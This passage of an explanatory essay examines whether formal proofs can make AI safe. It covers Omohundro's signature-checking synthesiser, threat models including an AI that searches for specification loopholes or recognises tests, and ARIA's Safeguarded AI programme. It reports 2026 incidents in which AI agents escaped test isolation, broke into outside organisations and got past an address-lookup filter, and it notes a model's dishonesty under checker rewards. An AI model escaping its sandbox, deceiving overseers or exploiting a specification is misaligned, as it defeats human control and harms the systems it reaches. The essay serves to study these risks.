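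Omohundro replied that the critics had misunderstood. He meant that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those. He did not expect a computer to work out which sequences are harmless. The critics' reading was understandable given the original wording, but the two versions lead to very different specifications.

The critics attacked a version in which the specification is roughly "every sequence the machine makes is harmless to people". Proving it would require a world model that covers viruses, immune systems and anything else that affects whether a sequence does harm, and nobody has such a model.

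Omohundro's version can be written as:

for every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then s carries a valid signature from the board

This statement is about a program that reads a sequence, checks a digital signature and turns a synthesiser on or off. The program is much closer to the message-checking code on the HACMS quadcopter than to a theory of biology, and existing tools could plausibly prove the statement.

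The proof would not show that the board was right to approve a sequence, and it would not limit what a user did with approved material after it left the machine. It would also depend on nobody being able to forge a signature. Omohundro notes that much of modern cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. If someone stole the board's secret key, the machine would accept the thief's signatures and still meet its specification.

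Dickson also objected that a buyer who receives a valid proof still has to know that it describes the actual machine, with no hidden changes to its wiring. Omohundro's design includes sensors that erase the machine's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. This could stop an altered machine from working if the sensors detect the tampering. But the sensors would not affect the unrestricted machines that laboratories already own, so governments would have to find and replace those.

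A list of forbidden sequences would be less disruptive than a list of approved ones, but also weaker. A genome of 30,000 letters has 90,000 variants that differ in a single letter, and about 4 billion that differ in two. A machine that blocked only exact matches would allow all of them, and deciding which were dangerous would raise the biological problem again. An approved list avoids this by blocking anything new until the board has reviewed it, but this delays legitimate research.

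The revised proposal therefore withstands the objection about biology, because people would make the biological judgement. It also confirms Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the problem has moved, in this case to a committee. That is an improvement, since laboratories already use committees to approve dangerous work.

### Four threat models

People in these disputes often disagree about what a proof is worth because they have different threats in mind.

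| Threat | What a proof can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | The chance of failure under a stated distribution | Whether the real disturbances follow that distribution |
| Small changes to an input | Every change within a stated size | Larger changes, and inputs the system already gets wrong |
| A human attacker | Every action through the channels in the model | Physical access, stolen keys and channels nobody modelled |
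| An AI that looks for the flaw | The same channels, however cleverly the AI uses them | Harmful actions that the specification permits |

Random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, are the easiest case. They are not timed to cause failure, so engineers can often bound the chance of failure by proof or testing. Omohundro accepts that test results give real bounds on the probability of errors when the conditions of use match those of the test. But if the gusts are stronger than the model assumes, the bound no longer applies.

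Local-robustness proofs cover small changes to inputs. Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned this threat model in 2018. They found few convincing examples of real attackers who would be limited to changes that people cannot see. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker may also be able to look for ordinary inputs that the system already misclassifies. Robustness proofs are still useful against slight sensor noise, but they provide little assurance against most deliberate attacks.

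Human attackers deliberately search for the rare failures that random testing misses, and can trigger a failure repeatedly once they find it. A proof that covers all inputs removes this advantage. The HACMS red team failed to escape from its partition, which suggests that such proofs can work in practice, at least against attackers without physical access.

Attackers can also work below the level that a proof describes. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until electrical interference changes the values in neighbouring cells. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover this attack.

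An AI that looks for flaws might do everything a human attacker can, but faster and in more places. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Proof has a clear advantage over testing here, because a proof about what a program can do holds whether or not the program recognises a test.

But the same AI may also produce the work that the gatekeeper checks. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 bridge designs that meet a specification has a dangerous weakness. A designer who picks among them without regard to the weakness has a 0.1 percent chance of choosing a dangerous one, while for an AI that is trying to make the bridge fail and can recognise the weakness, the chance is close to 100 percent. The proof that the design meets the specification is equally valid in both cases, but its practical value depends on what the designer is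 trying to do.

One participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay gave a software version of the problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of normal-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the Internet. The specification would have to describe everything the program might damage. Forbidding all outside contact would solve this, but then the program could do very little useful work.

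Omohundro's answer was to verify the other systems too. If the database had no such bug, the requests would be harmless. Verifying these systems means rebuilding much of the world's infrastructure, which he expects people to do only after large attacks.

### Layers of defence or a closed gap

Quinn Dougherty calls proof one layer in a "Swiss cheese" defence, where every layer has holes that people hope won't line up. He considers proving a trained model correct a nonstarter, and thinks few values or human purposes have specifications that would survive a determined search for loopholes. A proof about ordinary software closes the gap between the specification and the implementation, so attackers have to use either side channels or the gap between the specification and the world.

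A side channel is a way for information to leak that the specification does not describe. Suppose a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer when the first letters are right, so an attacker who can time it precisely can work out the password one letter at a time. The program's answers are always correct, so a proof that covers only those answers would miss the leak. Researchers can add timing to the specification only if they think of it first.

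Dougherty believes position papers have caused problems by presenting proof as a complete solution. According to him, Omohundro wrote in an email that he would rather try to close the world-specification gap than fully embrace layered defence.

Omohundro plans to express physics and engineering knowledge in proof assistants, with AI doing much of the translation. He argues that physicists already have a theory that covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineering models are based on it through a series of approximations. To counter Rowhammer, for instance, he would model the electrical behaviour of memory chips and rewrite programs so that they provably avoid the dangerous access patterns.

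This would close particular gaps and be valuable even if the larger plan failed. But a critic replied that scientists usually justify their approximations with measurements rather than deriving them from basic physics. Each improved model would therefore still rest on assumptions that someone had to test. The plan also offers no formula for what people want, the part Maurer had conceded in 1979.

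The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Omohundro conceded that people will probably have to combine verified components in unproven ways for some time. Under the layered approach, an attack with a 10 percent chance of getting through each of two independent layers has a 1 percent chance of getting through both. But an AI that can study both layers will look for attacks that get through both, so its chance of success is higher than 1 percent.

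### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents in tests or training reached systems their developers had not meant them to reach. The developers' reports provide some evidence about whether proof would have helped.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. A misconfiguration is usually a mistake in what people set the software to allow, so the software may have worked as designed. A verified kernel enforces whatever permissions it receives, so if someone mistakenly gives a test environment Internet access, the kernel will correctly let the traffic through.

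OpenAI's incidents are harder to classify. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The developers had assumed that the agents were isolated, which was clearly wrong, but the isolation could have failed because of either a programming fault or an incomplete design. Separately, Hugging Face's own software may also have had faults, some of which verified infrastructure might have removed.

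In September, according to the Press Trust of India's account of an OpenAI report, an agent in a training run got past a filter on Internet address lookups and queried an outside chatbot. If the filter's code failed to apply its own rules, trying to prove the code correct could have exposed the fault. If the code applied its rules correctly but the agent used a route they did not cover, the proof would have succeeded and the agent would still have got out. To prevent that, engineers would have to prove that the whole test environment has no path to the outside, using a description of the environment that includes every path.

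## Case reports of joint projects

The largest project to bring formal methods and AI safety together is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research funder ARIA. It began in 2024 to develop mathematical guarantees for the safety of powerful AI. Since late 2025 it has concentrated on helping AI agents write verified software, starting with cybersecurity. People from AI safety designed and directed the programme, but only one of its 22 theory projects had a lead known for alignment research.

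### The original plan

David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, was the programme's first director. In its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he argued that the usual ways of checking an AI model cover too little. Evaluators try a finite set of questions, but users can ask different ones or build the model into programs that call it repeatedly. He wanted a guarantee for every plausible starting condition in the setting where the system would work.

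Like Omohundro, he proposed a gatekeeper. AI systems would help people write a mathematical model of a task, such as balancing a power grid, and a specification of safety and success. A training process would turn a powerful AI model into a network that is easier to verify, and other AI systems would search for a proof that the network meets the specification. A verified program would check the proof. In situations the proof did not cover, a backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over, much as in the simplex architecture that Kathleen Fisher had suggested to Muehlhauser.

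One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the harm an AI causes compared with doing nothing. If a storm would have cut off 1,000 homes anyway, the specification counts only the additional homes that lose power because of the grid controller's actions. A controller that never acted would pass, so the specification must also require good performance.

Dalrymple soon relaxed his standard of proof after feedback on the first version. He also accepted estimates certain to become correct only as computing time grows without limit, provided developers had trained the system against an adversary. Such an estimate may still be wrong when somebody acts on it.

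The programme also had a political purpose. Dalrymple argued that rivals could rationally agree not to use superhuman AI without guarantees if the guaranteed approach took less than 15 years and produced more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI. He thought people currently expected it to take 30 years and produce 3 percent. These numbers are inputs to a simplified game-theory model, not measurements.

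### Who led the theory projects

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme gave its first funding to theorists. The table sorts the 22 projects on the programme's page by main field, using the project titles and the leads' general publication records.

| Main field | Project leads | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | Bonchi; Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Hadzihasanovic; Master and Mihejevs; Myers; Sobocinski; Staton; Zanasi | 10 |
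| Programming languages | Kammar; Kavvos; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Rajani and Orchard; Yoshida | 5 |
| Formal verification | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe; Gogioso; Silva | 5 |
| Complex systems | Rosas | 1 |
| Alignment | Kosoy | 1 |

Several leads could go in more than one row. For example, Sam Staton's work on probability belongs to programming languages as much as to category theory. Moving him would not affect the last row, where Vanessa Kosoy is the only clear case.

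Kosoy's project was on the mathematical theory of learning agents. An example in Dalrymple's thesis shows how close this work already was to that of the other theorists. Suppose a backup generator fails to start between 1 and 4 percent of the time, and engineers have no reason to prefer any figure in that range. If they chose 2.5 percent, they would be claiming knowledge they lack. They can instead keep the whole range, as a set of probability distributions, and require the system to be safe under every one of them. If the main supply fails on 2 percent of days, independently of the generator, the chance of a blackout on a given day is at most 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.08 percent.

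A refinement allows for processes that never finish by letting the probabilities add up to less than 1. According to Dalrymple, Kosoy, whose motive was entirely AI safety, had arrived at much the same structure as researchers studying the meaning of programs, and the two had done so independently. Dalrymple hoped the programme would unify the two versions.

By 6 November 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page marked seven of the 22 projects as closed, including Kosoy's. They may have ended on schedule, since ARIA had planned to fund the first phase only until September 2025. Because six other projects also closed, there is no sign that ARIA singled out alignment, but none of the 15 projects still active had a lead from that field.

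Alignment backgrounds were more common among the programme's leaders. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for June 2026, Dalrymple had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start and later replaced him, had spent nearly a decade on making advanced AI go well. In effect, people from AI safety set the problem and hired mathematicians and computer scientists to work on it.

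### A common language

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for theory proposals, asked the teams to jointly produce a single dissertation-length document defining a language, or a family of languages, for world models, specifications, neural networks and certificates. The language or languages had to handle many kinds of model, including differential equations, random processes and Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens moving between places. ARIA also wanted a small change to a model to require only a small change to the proofs, whereas in the seL4 project a small change sometimes required long repairs to the proofs.

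A common language matters because real systems span more than one model. Dalrymple's example was a lockdown that slows an epidemic and also changes the demand for electricity. An epidemiologist and a grid engineer may each have a good model, but someone has to define exactly how the output of one model feeds into the other.

Proofs about the parts do not automatically combine either. Suppose two controllers each drive an error towards zero when they run alone, according to dx/dt = −2x and dy/dt = −2y. Connecting them gives

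dx/dt = −2x + ky and dy/dt = −2y + kx

where k measures how strongly each disturbs the other. If k is 1, the function V = x² + y² changes at a rate of −4x² + 4xy − 4y², which is never more than −2V, so both errors still shrink. If k is 3 and the two errors are equal, then dx/dt = x and both grow without limit. Each controller's certificate was valid, but it assumed that the controller worked alone. A useful language would record that the two certificates combine only if k is between −2 and 2.

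ARIA bet on category theory to supply such a language. Mathematicians developed it to carry ideas from one branch of mathematics to another, as the University of Edinburgh's *Applied category theory featured in Quanta Magazine* explains, and can now use it to model the varied parts of complex systems. The mathematician John Baez, who watched the programme from outside, summarised the case for it in his blog post *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), writing that software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

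Dalrymple also had a reason from machine learning. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* warns researchers against building their own picture of the world into AI systems, because the world's complexity is endless. Dalrymple therefore wanted a framework in which people and AI systems could write and correct lists of the kinds of things that exist, rather than one fixed list.

His model of success was Edgar Codd's 1970 proposal to store data in tables with a common mathematical structure, which led to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Codd's tables all shared one simple structure, whereas ARIA wants to accommodate a dozen kinds of model that researchers developed separately for good reasons.

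The record of applied category theory offers limited support for the bet. Baez called for "green mathematics" in 2011 and tried to apply category theory to the climate, but according to the University of Edinburgh's account, the approach has not caught on in climate science. Topos Institute's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026) quotes the columnist Natalie Wolchover, who saw philosophical promise in the field but wrote that "time will tell" whether it helps. Topos's British branch depends largely on ARIA's money.

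### The change of course

ARIA had set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning parts of the gatekeeper. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, it cancelled the competition.

In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

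This account comes from the people who made the decision. It is plausible, since general-purpose models did improve quickly, but there may have been other reasons. In 2024 Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether the strand would attract strong enough participants in Britain. The strand was meant to test whether it could produce networks that were both useful and provably safe, but it never ran, so that is still unknown.

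ARIA then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems but continued the first. One team working on physical systems had interviewed more than 80 people in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA moved the main applications to cybersecurity, explaining that AI progress had refuted its earlier hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI "might not be made openly available".

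Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive around this time, and Dalrymple cited her HACMS programme as evidence that verified software can resist attackers. Her arrival may have made cybersecurity a more natural choice. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the Internet instead of dedicated wires.

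In May 2026 a new thesis, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the revised plan.

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can work safely behind a gatekeeper | Let many AI agents produce verified software and models quickly |
| First applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials, mobile networks | Cybersecurity |
| The £18 million | Machine learning at one organisation | Open-source tools |
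| Route to lower catastrophic risk | International agreement on guarantees, and defences against rogue AI | A society that is harder to damage |

Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She kept the wider ambition of verifying physical systems and scientific models, but as a later goal. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 focused on which security-critical systems people could verify with current AI. It had one track for teams that build and verify components and another for teams that attack them. The second track is sensible because testers have repeatedly found faults in verified software, both in the assumptions behind the proofs and in the code the proofs didn't cover.

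By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed the programme under the research area "Trust Everything, Everywhere" instead of "Mathematics for Safe AI". According to the notes for *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview with Dalrymple on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the theorists' document was due in September and the programme was on track to have usable tools by the end of 2027. The notes also describe Kolm, an early database of proofs designed to work with Lean.

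### What participants say about working together

In its 2024 call, ARIA wrote that mathematical modelling was divided into groups that did not know one another's concepts, and called this division "part of the problem to be solved". It did not expect any applicant to understand the whole list of requirements. The teams would meet every quarter to look for ways to make their work compatible.

ARIA also judged success partly by collaboration. Twice a year, it would confidentially survey the teams on whether they used one another's results and how collaborative they found their peers. It wanted to approximate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a member adds to a group. If two results are useless separately but worth 10 together, each is credited with 5. A theorist who proved something deep that nobody else could use would score poorly.

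Combining the teams' formalisms proved hard. Baez wrote in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, that David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was originally supposed to do this, which "would be a huge job". In November 2025, as about 60 people met in Edinburgh, Baez reported that Dalrymple had kept only a few teams on the main project and left the others free to do what they wanted. The remaining work was a software core based on category theory, Myers's theory of how to build systems from smaller parts, and some examples. Myers, Matteo Capucci and others were to write about 300 pages on how it all fits together.

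Baez knows many of the participants but was not one, and he apologised in advance for any errors. If he is right, ARIA went from 22 projects to a common language mostly by choosing a framework and partly by merging what the teams had built.

Some joint work followed. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who lead separate verification projects, also published together on certificates in 2026. But they had been co-authors since at least 2020, so ARIA did not introduce them.

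The participants' motives are mixed. Capucci, replying to Baez's August 2025 post, described the programme as "next-gen control theory", using machine learning to run processes such as electricity grids safely and efficiently. He said that much of the toolkit combined existing methods, but that doing all of it at once was new. He believed the results would do more good than harm, but he did not mention misaligned AI. On that statement alone, he would not count as a researcher who moved into AI safety, even though he has a central role in one of its largest programmes.

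In *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez (2025) wrote that his colleagues were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". He stayed out of AI himself, although he thought it better for category theorists to work on safety than on making AI more powerful. His ideas had already reached the field, because mathematics he developed, which his team uses to model epidemics, had helped inspire Myers's theory.

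Baez's and Capucci's comments are better evidence of how hard it is to coordinate specialists within mathematics and computer science than of how mathematicians work with alignment researchers, since neither describes the two groups working side by side. There is no similar programme for comparison, so nobody can say whether a larger share of alignment researchers, or a smaller share of category theorists, would have changed the result.

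### Arquint's proof and Sun's keynote

Linard Arquint's work on verifying cryptographic code is a small example of what ARIA now wants to make routine. In his Future of Life Institute profile, he describes verifying a core algorithm that the Go programming language's standard library uses to generate RSA private keys. He asked the AI coding tool Claude Code to adapt an existing proof to Go's version of the algorithm, but it failed several times. Arquint investigated and found that the Go code did not meet its specification.

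A toy key shows how this can happen without anyone noticing. RSA starts with two prime numbers, p and q, and a public number, e. The private number, d, must be chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 5, q = 11 and e = 3, then (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40 and d can be 27, since 3 × 27 = 81. If the specification asks for the smallest positive d but the code returns 67, every message would still decrypt correctly, since 3 × 67 = 201 also leaves a remainder of 1. Ordinary tests would pass, but no one could prove that the code meets its specification, because 67 is not the smallest positive d.

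Arquint does not say what the real mismatch was or whether an attacker could have used it. He changed the code, proved the new version correct and began working with the Go team to get the change accepted. For one of Katz and colleagues' aircraft properties, people instead decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong. In both cases a person had to judge whether to correct the software or the specification.

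When an AI agent fails to find a proof, the agent may not be good enough or the claim may be false. Arquint had the experience to suspect that the claim was false. A less expert user might have blamed the tool and moved on, or let the agent weaken the specification until a proof went through. Because Arquint chose to report a success, his account doesn't show how often failed proofs lead to real discoveries.

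In October 2025 Jun Sun of Singapore Management University, a co-founder of the PAT model checker, gave a keynote titled *AI Safety through Programming?* at a workshop on language models and programming languages, part of a joint conference in Singapore. In the abstract, Sun (2025) argued that his field had long worked on specifying behaviour, preventing errors and guaranteeing properties by design. But he noted that modern AI systems seem "unprogrammable" because they are opaque and partly random and have no explicit semantics. He asked whether programming could still be a foundation for AI safety.

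The invitation shows that the workshop's organisers considered AI safety a suitable subject for their field, but not how many people in the audience agreed. Sun was concerned with safety, reliability and accountability in critical settings. These concerns overlap with alignment, but people can share them without believing in catastrophic risk from AI. He also wanted to rethink specification and semantics for AI systems themselves, which is more ambitious than having AI write programs that existing tools can check.

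### Whether verifying AI-written software is alignment work

ARIA's cancelled strand would have trained networks whose own behaviour people could prove safe, at least on particular tasks. In the new plan, AI systems mostly produce the proofs, starting with proofs that ordinary software is safe. A verified firewall does not change what any AI system tries to do, so if alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend, ARIA has moved away from it.

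ARIA is not alone in this. At the end of 2025, a newsletter called "Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI" changed its name to Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025). Its author still liked the 2024 paper that the old name came from, but found it "very scifi" and saw more value in relatively easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default. The author also thought the word "guarantee" did not fit well with layered defence.

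The best argument that the new work contributes to AI safety is that it does not depend on trusting the AI. In the podcast interview, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel. Only software or small neural networks with a valid proof would be let out. This approach keeps part of the gatekeeper idea but gives up the hope that everyone will adopt it.

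A hostile AI could still choose the most harmful design that a specification permits. According to the podcast's notes, Dalrymple proposes adding as many as 50 tie-breaking rules so that only one answer is acceptable. If several delivery routes are equally short, for example, the specification could require the one that comes first alphabetically, leaving the AI no choice it could use to pass on a hidden message or select a weakness. The answer could still be bad, but only because of the specification or bad luck. Dalrymple estimated that tasks of this kind could eventually account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP, so most uses of AI would need other protection.

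He also suggested in November 2025 that AI companies could train models on ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. This would help against models that cheat on tests, but not against careless specifications. Dalrymple seems to have become warier of such training. By mid-2026, according to the podcast's notes, he was urging companies to stop using rewards from automatic checkers, which he blamed for dishonesty in one of OpenAI's models.

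His own career is good evidence for a division of labour. He still advises the programme but now argues that developers can train AI systems to be wise and good, and that such systems could use formal tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against rogue ones. He bases this partly on his conversations with successive models. Unlike a certificate that anyone can check, this evidence is, he says, so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence". Ammann is developing the proof tools and leaves training leading models to others.

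The current programme is best described as a division of labour, but the two halves are not independent. Ammann writes that AI agents can help with formal methods without being trusted blindly, but how much they help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

The specification is the weak point, because ARIA wants AI systems to help write that too. If one agent leaves out a requirement, another can exploit the omission and still supply a valid proof. ARIA is paying for tools that help people find missing requirements and hidden assumptions, but those people will have to review the work of many agents, each writing much faster than a person can read.
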